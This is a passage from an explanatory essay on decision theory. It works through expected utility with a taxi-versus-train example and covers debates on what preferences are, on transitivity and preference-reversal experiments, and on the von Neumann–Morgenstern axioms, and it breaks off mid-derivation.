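# Preference, Belief and Instrumental Rationality in Decision Theory

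## The parts of a decision and the kinds of rationality

Decision theory studies how agents should choose, and how they do choose, when they cannot be sure what their choices will bring about. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The choice may be as small as whether to take a bus or a taxi, or as large as whether to try to change a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which gives both examples, treats the theory as a minimal account of rationality. The theory concerns how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together, and leaves aside whether the desires are good or the beliefs reasonable. The orthodox version is expected utility theory, whose parts are all present in a single ordinary decision.

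### A trip to the airport

A traveller has a flight to catch and can take a taxi or a train. The taxi is quicker and more pleasant, but a traffic jam would make her miss the flight. The train is dull and always gets there in time. Suppose these results matter to her as follows:

| | Road clear | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | pleasant ride, catches flight: 100 | misses flight: 0 |
| Train | dull ride, catches flight: 75 | dull ride, catches flight: 75 |

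She thinks the probability of a jam is 0.2. To compare the two options, she multiplies each number in a row by the probability of its column and adds the results. The taxi comes to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and the train comes to 75 whatever the traffic, so she should take the taxi. If a radio bulletin then raises her probability of a jam to 0.3, the taxi drops to 70 and she should take the train. In general, the taxi is worth 100 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a jam. When p is 0.25, this equals 75, and she may take either.

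The taxi and the train are her options. The columns are states, ways the world might be that she does not control and is unsure about. Each cell describes an outcome, and the description must include everything she cares about. The statistician Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, lets outcomes involve money, health, the approval of friends or even the will of God. The 75 therefore already includes the train fare and the boredom, and subtracting them again would count them twice. In Savage's theory, an option is a row of the table, a function that assigns an outcome to each state.

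Her preference is her attitude of ranking one option above another, and philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude this is. The 0.2 is her degree of belief, or credence, that there will be a jam. The numbers in the cells are utilities, which represent her preferences among outcomes, and the weighted sum for each row is that option's expected utility.

Suppose she had listed "I catch the flight" and "I miss it" as the two states in her table. The taxi is the nicer ride, so it would look better in both columns, and she would conclude that she should take it however bad the traffic. That would be a mistake, because her chance of missing the flight depends on which option she picks. Savage's method gives the right answer only if the states are independent of the acts, as Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*.

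She could instead compare only the worst result in each row and pick the row where it is least bad. This rule, maximin, favours the train. Maximax, which compares only the best results, favours the taxi. Darren Bradley, in *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, rejects both rules because they ignore probability. Maximin would favour the train even if the chance of a jam were one in a million, and maximax would favour the taxi even if a jam were nearly certain.

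A good decision can still turn out badly. If she takes the taxi at 0.2 and hits a jam, the train was the better choice given the facts, even though the taxi was better given her information. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, borrow a starker case from Judith Thomson. Someone walks into a dark office and flips the light switch, and by a chain of coincidences nobody could have foreseen, this causes a dangerous flash in the house next door. There was a compelling reason not to flip the switch, but flipping it was perfectly rational. Expected utility theory uses the agent's own probabilities, so it assesses choices relative to the agent's information rather than all the facts.

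### What to believe and what to do

The traveller had to settle how likely a jam was and whether to take the taxi. The first question belongs to theoretical reason, which deals with what to believe, and the second to practical reason, which deals with what to do or intend. Wallace and Kiesewetter think it arguably better to treat both as governed by norms than to say that theoretical reason is about facts and explanations and only practical reason is about what one ought to do. A traffic bulletin is a reason to believe something and a cheap fare is a reason to do something, and the reasoner has to weigh both kinds of reason properly. Either kind of reasoning can go wrong. The traveller might conclude that she ought to take the train and then join the taxi queue anyway, a failing that philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

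The arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.2 was a sensible estimate. Suppose the traveller has heard every bulletin announce that the motorway is closed, but still puts the chance of a jam at 0.2 and calls a taxi. Her choice fits her beliefs and desires, but she is at fault for ignoring her evidence. A second traveller has the same utilities, puts the chance at 0.3, and also calls a taxi. By the theory's standard, her choice does not fit her own attitudes, and we can tell this without knowing what the bulletins said. Philosophers call the first traveller's failure to respond correctly to reasons a lapse of substantive rationality, and the second's incoherent attitudes a lapse of structural rationality.

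Judgments of incoherence are oddly neutral, in that people with opposing views can share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he should not hold both.

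Philosophers dispute how the two notions relate. Some, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. They argue that whether someone is rational depends only on what is in her mind, and her reasons can change without her mind changing. In Broome's example, Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she has no idea of this, so she is not irrational. Defenders of the substantive notion reply that rationality requires a response only to the reasons one's evidence makes available. That reply seems adequate to the example, since it implies that Lois is not irrational but the traveller who heard the bulletins is.

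Others try to reduce coherence to reasons. On their view, a set of attitudes is incoherent when, in every situation, at least one of them lacks the support of reasons. This view has trouble with cases where the evidence permits more than one degree of belief. Suppose it permits a degree of belief of either 0.6 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 that it will not. Someone who combines 0.61 for rain with 0.4 for no rain has two attitudes that are each permissible but incoherent together, since they add up to 1.01. To save the reduction, one has to deny that evidence is ever this permissive or claim that adopting one of the attitudes changes the reasons for the other.

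Expected utility theory is mainly about coherence. Buchak divides the coherence it requires into three parts, and the traveller could fail in any of them. Her desires would be incoherent if she preferred the pleasant ride to the dull one, the dull one to the missed flight, and the missed flight to the pleasant ride. Her beliefs would be incoherent if she gave a jam a probability of 0.3 and a clear road 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Or her desires and beliefs might both be coherent, but her choice might not follow from them.

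### Prescribing, predicting and interpreting

The advice to the traveller was a prescription, which is the oldest use of the theory. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, written in Latin in 1738 (Bernoulli 1954), advises a merchant called Caius, whose goods will fetch 10,000 rubles if they reach St Petersburg by sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. Bernoulli assumes that a small gain adds less utility the more one already owns, and calculates that Caius should insure only if the rest of his fortune is under about 5,043 rubles. One can use such a calculation to guide one's own conduct or to assess somebody else's. Savage suggests testing the principles behind it by asking yourself how you would react if you noticed that you were violating them.

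Descriptive decision theory studies how people actually choose, not how they ought to. An economist might use it to predict how many travellers will switch to the train when traffic jams become more common. Researchers in this field have largely abandoned expected utility theory because people depart from it in regular ways. The best-known replacement is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In their model, people first simplify the options and then weigh them. They judge results against a reference point, so someone who expects $2,000 treats any smaller sum as a loss.

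The remaining use is to work backwards from a person's choices to her beliefs and preferences. Suppose a friend knows which forecasts the traveller trusts, and sees her take the taxi whenever the chance of a jam is 0.2 and the train whenever it is 0.3. If the missed flight has utility 0 and the pleasant ride has utility 100, the friend can infer that the train is worth between 70 and 80 to her. Without knowing the forecasts he could infer much less, since taking the taxi might mean that she thinks jams are unlikely or that she does not much mind missing flights. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis made this kind of inference part of a general account of how people understand one another. On Lewis's version, interpreting someone at all means treating her as acting, more or less, to maximise expected utility.

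If interpreting people requires assuming that they follow the rule, it is hard to see how anyone could break it, and a rule that nobody can break is useless as a prescription. Buchak answers that interpretation requires only that people approximately follow the rule. Suppose someone normally carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We assign her the beliefs and desires that fit most of her choices, and attribute the exception to carelessness or confusion rather than a new enjoyment of getting wet. The rule can therefore still serve as a prescription, but Buchak acknowledges that the method has trouble with people whose beliefs or desires really are inconsistent, because it involves looking for a consistent set.

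### From Pascal to Jeffrey

In 1654 Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, and proposed giving each player his expected winnings. He measured value in money and took the probabilities from the game. Bernoulli replaced money with utility. He considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, and thought that a very poor man could reasonably sell it for 9,000 ducats, while a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. But he used the same logarithmic formula for everyone's utility, and still calculated probabilities by counting equally possible cases.

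In 1926, Frank Ramsey treated both probability and utility as personal to the individual. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004), his main aim was to develop a logic of partial belief, which he measured through a person's preferences among gambles. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped his psychological interpretation of these probabilities and treated them as a consistency condition on acting to maximise expected utility.

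In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from preferences among gambles. They took probability to be long-run frequency because a subjective notion would not suit their purpose. Ten years later, Savage proved a theorem that derives both personal probabilities and personal utilities from preferences among acts, without being given the probabilities of their outcomes.

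Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) dropped the separation between acts, states and outcomes by treating them all as propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. To prefer one act to another is then to prefer the news that one will perform the first to the news that one will perform the second. Critics object that this can rank an act highly merely because it is a sign of something good, even if it does nothing to cause it.

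### What the example leaves open

The traveller's calculation was easy because the table already gave the numbers. She might get the probability of 0.2 from a forecast, or reveal it by the bets she would accept. The utility of 75 is harder to obtain, since people cannot simply find their utilities by introspection. The usual method starts by finding the risk of a jam at which she would be indifferent between the taxi and the train.

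It is also unclear what the 75 measures. It must represent more than a ranking, because raising it to 90 would keep her outcomes in the same order but make the taxi, with an expected utility of 80 at a 0.2 chance of a jam, the worse option. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that utilities could represent anything more than order. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, their doubt threatened the whole theory, because which option was best would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that the theory of heat also began with only the sense that one body is warmer than another, and the temperature scale came later. But even a good scale does not settle whether utility is something real in the traveller's mind, such as the strength of a desire, or only a compact way to record her preferences.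 If it is only a record, "maximise expected utility" can only mean that her preferences should have a certain pattern, not that she should pursue some quantity.

The old argument for maximising was that it gives the best average result in the long run, which is true but gives little reason to maximise to someone with only one flight to catch. Buchak reports that such arguments have fallen out of favour, and that defenders now argue for the axioms, the conditions on preference from which the rule follows. Wallace and Kiesewetter list several kinds of apparently sensible people who do not maximise: those who settle for what is good enough, those who stick to an earlier plan without recalculating, and those who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average. Suppose the traveller takes the train when the taxi carries a 0.2 risk of missing the flight, because she refuses to gamble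 with this flight. A defender of the theory can say that the table was wrong and that she must value a missed flight at less than −25, since only then does the taxi's average fall below 75. She may answer that she accepts the values in the table but minds the gamble itself.

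## What a preference is

The traveller's 75 for the train records her preferences, so it can't be more definite than they are. Many economists hold that "she prefers the taxi" summarises what she chooses or would choose. Most philosophers think it describes something in her mind, usually a judgement, that explains her choices. The plausibility of decision theory's axioms depends a good deal on which view is right.

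### The ordering axioms

Write A ≽ B for "the agent ranks A at least as high as B". Two further relations follow by definition:

- Strict preference: A ≻ B means that A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- Indifference: A ~ B means that A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

The axioms are then:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: for any options A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

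Someone whose preferences are complete and transitive can rank any finite set of options from best to worst, with ties where she is indifferent. Completeness rules out gaps in the ranking, and transitivity rules out loops. A gap means that she has reached no verdict on two options, so neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A is true of her. If she is indifferent between two jobs, however, she has compared them and found them equally good.

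### Preference as a pattern of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. He started instead from what people buy. His main condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a shopper buys basket B when she could have afforded basket C, she buys C only when she can't afford B.

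Suppose basket B holds four loaves and two bottles of wine, and basket C holds two loaves and three bottles. When bread costs £1 and wine £2, each basket costs £8, and a shopper buys B. Later bread costs £2 and wine £1, so B costs £10 and C costs £7. If she has £8 to spend and buys C, her choices are consistent with the axiom, because she could not afford B. If she has £10 and buys C, she breaks the axiom, because she could have bought B again.

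As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson's axiom did not yield everything the older theory implied about demand, but Hendrik Houthakker added conditions in 1950 that yielded the rest. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not observed. Beck argues against the further claim that a preference is nothing more than the pattern in the choices.

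For Savage, a person prefers one act to another if she would choose it when she had to decide between just those two. Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, interprets preference in this sense as a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. Sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water, and even though it will not dissolve in ice. Similarly, a person can prefer an option she has never had the chance to take, and can fail to take an option she prefers because of error or a burst of temper.

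In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objected that people also act from commitment. Someone may work to stop torture because she thinks it wrong, even though it does not distress her, and may knowingly make herself worse off by doing so. An economist who infers her preference from her choice, and her advantage from her preference, will wrongly conclude that the choice made her better off. According to Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, Sen accepted defining "preferred" as either "chosen" or "better for the chooser", provided nobody used both definitions at once. Sen had also asked, in 1973, why choices should obey the weak axiom. If the shopper has a stable ranking of baskets, she has a reason to follow it each time she buys. Without such a ranking, she lacks that reason to avoid buying one basket in March and the other in April.

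False beliefs cause another problem. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Her choice does not show that she prefers wasabi, and anyone who assumes it does will predict her next meal badly. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that economists must allow some psychology into their account of the options. On this approach, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream, and her preference can still be her choice between options described as she sees them. The concession seems larger than it sounds, because an observer can no longer identify the options just by looking at the table. He has to find out what Sam believes, just as the traveller's friend needed to know which forecasts she trusted.

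If a preference is a pattern of choice, preferences may also fail to explain choices. On this view, "she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" seems to mean only that she ordered it because she orders that sort of thing. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, accepts this consequence and says that preferences do not cause choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that fitting a choice into a wider pattern can explain it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, goes further and argues that dispositions to choose can be causes.

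The example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents from two groups live on a grid. Each agent stays where it is if its own group makes up a large enough share of its neighbours, and otherwise moves to the nearest free cell where it does. When the groups are about the same size, the grid stays mixed if the required share is below one third and divides if it is above. Since changing the required share changes the outcome, the disposition to stay or move in this way, whether it comes from fear, habit or affection, counts as a cause on any view that ties causation to what would have happened otherwise. This seems to explain why neighbourhoods divide, but it is less helpful for explaining why a particular family moved.

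### Preference as evaluation

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. Someone prefers A to B if she ranks A above B in the light of everything she considers relevant. This is broader than liking, so a man who would enjoy a party more but visits his aunt out of duty prefers, in Hausman's sense, to visit his aunt. Commitment is then one of the considerations that shape a preference and no longer conflicts with it. The drawback is that economists cannot use the word "preference" to distinguish duty from pleasure, as Sen wanted them to do.

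An evaluation can also rank things that nobody gets to choose between. Voters have preferences about who wins an election, although no single voter picks the winner. Analysing a game also requires each player to rank outcomes that her opponent's move will determine.

For Bradley, to prefer A to B is to judge that A is better, all things considered, where this judgement takes the form of a disposition to choose A when both are available. Since a preference is a judgement, we can ask whether it is consistent with other judgements. "Better" here means more worthy of choice, not more virtuous or beautiful, because the judgement is a disposition to choose. Someone who judges that she should take the train but has no tendency to take it does not, on this account, prefer the train. Bradley allows that some of these dispositions will never lead to a choice, such as a preference that one's grandchildren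 have happy lives.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that accounts of this kind credit people with attitudes they do not have. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she likes the taste of coffee better, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. A decision theorist who lists the outcomes as "coffee" and "tea" finds her inconsistent, and to avoid this must list outcomes such as "coffee, with no meeting, when there is enough left for the flatmate". Thoma doubts that people rank such detailed outcomes before choosing a drink. She prefers to treat the detailed ranking as a description of what she does, and to explain her choices by simple attitudes such as her liking for coffee. The theory then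 also applies to rats and pigeons, whose choices it fits quite well, without any assumption about how they think.

Beck answers that preferences can have this generality and still be mental states. A functionalist identifies a mental state by what produces it and what it leads to, and does not need to know the mechanism in the brain or the pigeon. Francesco Guala holds a similar view but does not use the word "mental". He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that quite different mechanisms can underlie them. Thoma's case seems strong against the idea that people consciously work out a detailed ranking and then consult it, but it is weaker against these looser views, which do not require her to have thought about the flatmate at all.

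Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the mental reading on scientific grounds. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), they compare preferences to electrons, which nobody sees but physicists accept because their best theories need them. In related work, they propose an account of where preferences come from. At any time, certain properties of the options matter to the agent. Call the set of these properties M, and write M(A) for those that option A has. The agent also has a standing ranking of combinations of properties, and she prefers A to B exactly when M(A) ranks above M(B). She is therefore indifferent between options that have the same properties in M. Her preferences can change because M changes, while her ranking of combinations stays the same.

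This explains the coffee example rather well. On an ordinary morning, M contains only good taste, so the agent prefers coffee. When there is a meeting, M also contains calmness, and if the agent ranks calm without the better taste above the better taste without calm, they prefer tea. The detailed preference that worried Thoma then follows from a few simple attitudes, and the agent doesn't have to store it.

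### What becomes of the axioms

If preference is choice, completeness is almost guaranteed. Yasgur sets out an argument by the economist Michael Mandler, who imagines threatening a hesitant agent with something far worse unless she picks A or B. She will pick one, and her choice counts as her preference. On the evaluative reading, completeness is not guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. A person may have no view on how these compare, and many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements people make but does not require them to make those judgements. Most decision theorists settle for Jeffrey's weaker requirement that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking the other rules. A later section covers models that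 leave the gaps open.

Forced choices give little support to transitivity, however. Suppose an agent cannot compare a career in law with one in music, and a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the matter. When forced to choose, she picks law over music one day and music over the better-paid law job another day. She also picks the better-paid law job over the ordinary one. Her choices form a cycle, but only the last reflects a judgement about which option is better, and that judgement is sensible. Mandler concludes that choice supports completeness and judgements of welfare support transitivity, but that no single reading of "preference" supports both. This is awkward for the standard theory, which assumes that the same relation satisfies both axioms.

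Transitivity has critics even when preferences are understood as judgements. Larry Temkin argues that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Speed might matter most between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, so there is no obvious reason to expect the three verdicts to be transitive. Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. On his view, the desirability of a fully described car does not depend on what it is compared with, and if the comparison changes what the buyer gets, the description should mention it. Another defence, discussed in its own section below, is that an agent with cyclical preferences will pay for a series of trades that leads back to the option they started with.

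### The last apple

A dinner guest sees one apple in the bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking this apple and z taking the other. She chooses x from the menu {x, y} and y from the menu {x, y, z}. This breaks the weak axiom, since she chooses each of x and y when the other is available. It also breaks a condition that economists call α, which requires that an option chosen from one menu also be chosen from any smaller menu drawn from the first that still contains it.

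The guest's choices are reasonable. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, which contains the example, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. An older case, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), is easier to explain. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon and not steak, then switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He infers from the longer menu that the cook is probably good, so his beliefs about the steak change. The guest learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of a second, but that presence changes what she would be doing by taking the first.

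Broome answers that "taking an apple" does not fully describe the outcome. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes, because a person may reasonably care about leaving some for others. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he treats the preferences of Maurice the same way. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle if staying at home is a single outcome, but not if staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home without having refused them.

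Whenever somebody chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a defender can remove the cycle by distinguishing "A when B was the alternative" from "A when C was the alternative". If this were always allowed, no one could violate transitivity, so the requirement would be useless as advice. Broome therefore counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

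Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. Asked to choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, people tend to take the certain option. When the same options are described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, they tend to gamble. It is hard to see how the wording could give anyone a reason to choose differently, so by Broome's rule the redescription does not excuse the different choices.

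Bermúdez objects that the rule is circular, because to apply it we must already know which preferences are rational, which is what the theory was supposed to determine. It may be less circular than this suggests, since one can see that it is reasonable to mind being greedy without appealing to transitivity. But that judgement still comes from outside the axioms, as Broome accepts. He thinks a theory that requires only coherence, and assumes nothing about what it is reasonable to care about, places no constraints on preferences.

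Those who do not want to judge desires can instead take the more permissive view that the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes differ. Transitivity still constrains preferences on this view. Maurice ranks merely staying at home above Rome, Rome above the mountains, and the mountains above staying at home after refusing them. He must therefore prefer merely staying at home to staying at home after refusing the mountains. If he does not care about that difference, his preferences are intransitive by his own standards. But no one can offer him a choice between having and not having refused an offer, so he cannot show this preference in a direct choice. This reply is therefore available only to someone who thinks a preference is more than a choice.

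Dietrich and List's properties provide a different check on redescriptions. If the guest declined the apple because taking it would leave none for others, and that property still matters to her, it should also affect whether she takes the last slice of cake. A redescription that bears on only one choice looks like an excuse.

### Reversals and circles in the laboratory

All sides in these disputes assume that people have fairly definite preferences to interpret. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that put this in doubt. They used pairs of bets with almost the same average return. In one pair, the safer bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average return of $3.95. The riskier bet offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average return of $3.94. In their first experiment, 173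 students chose between the bets in six pairs, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

Someone who chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one violates transitivity, if each price is the sum they find exactly as good as the bet. The riskier bet is as good as the larger sum and the safer bet is as good as the smaller sum, so they should prefer the riskier bet.

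The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a fault in the experiments and tried to eliminate the effect. In a study published in 1979, they paid 44 students a flat fee and had 46 others play one of their decisions, picked at random, for real money. When students on the flat fee chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time. Among those playing for real money, the figure was 70%. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet and pricing the safer one higher, was far less common. Carelessness alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern, and the incentives did not remove it.

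The students' reversals could have come from intransitive preferences or from badly set prices. To separate the two, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from intransitivity. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the riskier bet, meaning they asked more for it than a sum they preferred to the bet. Thinking about a price in dollars apparently draws attention to the dollars one might win. These results are less damaging to the ordering axioms than one might expect, but they undermine the idea that people have a settled ranking that any sensible question will reveal, because an economist who collected only prices would attribute the opposite preference to the same student as one who collected only choices.

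Tversky had looked for circles directly in a study of 1969, with these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without figures, so that neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart by their odds. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but to notice the odds when comparing A with E. From 18 Harvard students he selected eight who had shown some tendency to do this, and gave each of them every pair 20 times. Most of them usually chose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, but E over A. Because he selected subjects for this tendency, the result shows that such patterns occur but not how common they are.

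Tversky's experiment may not show that anyone's preferences were intransitive. People did not choose the same way every time, so Tversky counted a preference as whatever someone chose in more than half of the trials. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that these majority choices can form a cycle even if every ranking the person holds is transitive. Suppose someone's mood varies, and she spends a third of her time with each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. She will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

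A stricter test uses the fact that any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The frequencies of these three choices therefore cannot add up to more than 2, however her moods vary. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If each were 80%, they would add up to 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and reconsidered more than 20 other studies. They found that much of the supposed evidence of intransitivity was consistent with transitive preferences. In a new experiment with 18 people and an updated version of Tversky's gambles, mixtures of transitive rankings fitted nearly everyone's choices.

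This supports transitivity more than it supports stability. A person who fits the model by drifting between rankings never violates transitivity at any one moment, but she has no single ranking for a utility function to represent.

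## How preferences between lotteries yield a utility scale

Suppose the traveller has a settled ranking, with the pleasant ride first, the dull ride second and the missed flight last. We cannot infer from this ranking alone that the dull ride is worth 75. To get such a number, we also need her preferences between options whose outcomes depend on chance.

### Numbers that only rank

If someone ranks a finite set of options completely and transitively, we can number the options so that she prefers the one with the higher number in any pair and is indifferent when the numbers are equal. Such a numbering is called an ordinal utility function. Only the order of its numbers is meaningful, so the traveller's three outcomes could get 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8.

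Averages of ordinal numbers mean nothing, because they depend on which set of numbers we happened to pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each offering an even chance of two outcomes:

| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 or 4, average 3 | 0 or 5, average 2.5 |
| Top outcome renumbered | 2 or 4, average 3 | 0 or 10, average 5 |

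The four outcomes are in the same order in both lines, but the second gamble now has the higher average.

Expected utility therefore needs a richer scale, though not as rich as the one for length. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the difference. With length, only the unit is a convention, so an arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. With Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero is a convention too, so 20°C is not really twice as hot as 10°C (the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F). But equal differences on one scale are still equal on the other. A scale like this is called an interval scale, and it is enough for expected utility because changing the unit and the zero never changes which option has the higher average utility.

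### Calibrating the train

To build an interval scale for the traveller, we assign a utility of 1 to her best outcome, the pleasant ride, and 0 to her worst, the missed flight. These numbers are arbitrary, like the marks for freezing and boiling on a thermometer. She then chooses between the train and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Suppose she takes the lottery when p is 0.99, takes the train when p is 0.1, and is indifferent when p is 0.75. At p = 0.75, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. Since she is indifferent between the two, the train's utility is also 0.75.

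The scale can extend beyond these two marks. Suppose she prefers a first-class upgrade to the pleasant ride. If she is indifferent between the pleasant ride for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of the upgrade and a 50% chance of a missed flight, the upgrade has utility 2, since 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If she finds a missed flight as good as an 80% chance of the pleasant ride and a 20% chance of a road accident, the accident has utility −4, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

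The method runs the rule of maximising expected utility backwards, from choices to desires. This is the textbook's answer to the worry that the method is circular because it uses the rule to find the utilities that the rule needs. Measuring anything hidden requires an assumption about how it affects something visible, as when people read temperature from the height of a column of mercury. The assumption could still be false of the traveller. If she preferred the train to every lottery between the best and the worst outcome, however good the odds, the method could not assign the train a utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what her preferences must be like for the method to succeed.

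### Four axioms

Write [pL, (1 − p)M] for the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. L, M and N can be any lotteries, including ones that yield a single outcome for certain. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for all lotteries. The other two are:

- Continuity: if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, there is a p strictly between 0 and 1 such that [pL, (1 − p)N] ~ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
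- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if [pL, (1 − p)N] ≽ [pM, (1 − p)N]. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Suppose the traveller prefers the train to the bus. Independence then requires her to prefer "train if the coin lands heads, stay at home if tails" to "bus if heads, stay at home if tails", however she feels about staying at home. The requirement seems hard to deny, though many people violate it in gambles described in a later section.

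Completeness is more demanding here than it was for jobs or holidays, because the theorem covers every mixture of every pair of lotteries. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Aumann thought some of the choices are so hypothetical that a person might feel unable to reach an honest decision about them.

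Stefánsson also lists a fifth axiom, reduction of compound lotteries, which other versions build into the definition of a lottery. Under this axiom, only the final probabilities matter. Winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row is as good as winning £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn that also holds seven white ones, because both chances are one in eight. The axiom therefore rules out preferring the coin tosses because their suspense is enjoyable.

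### From the axioms to expected utility

Suppose two shuttle services also run to the airport, and the traveller knows their records:

| | Pleasant ride, catches flight | Dull ride, catches flight | Misses flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shuttle B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The axioms settle which one she should prefer, and the reasoning is a small version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof:

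1. Calibrate each outcome. By continuity, every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. For the dull ride, that lottery has a 0.75 chance of the best.
2. Substitute. By independence, she can replace the dull ride in each shuttle's record with this lottery, and the result is exactly as good as the original.
3. Reduce. Shuttle A now offers the best outcome with probability 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7, and Shuttle B with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.725. Otherwise she misses the flight.
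4. Compare. She prefers the higher chance of the best outcome, so by transitivity she prefers Shuttle B.

Independence also explains why a higher chance of the best outcome must be better. The two reduced lotteries are the same except for 0.025 of the probability, which goes to the best outcome in one and to the worst in the other. By independence, what they have in common cannot affect her ranking, so she must prefer the lottery that gives the remaining 0.025 to the best outcome.

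In general, let a lottery yield outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome that makes her indifferent between the calibrating lottery and x. After step 3, her total chance of the best outcome is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

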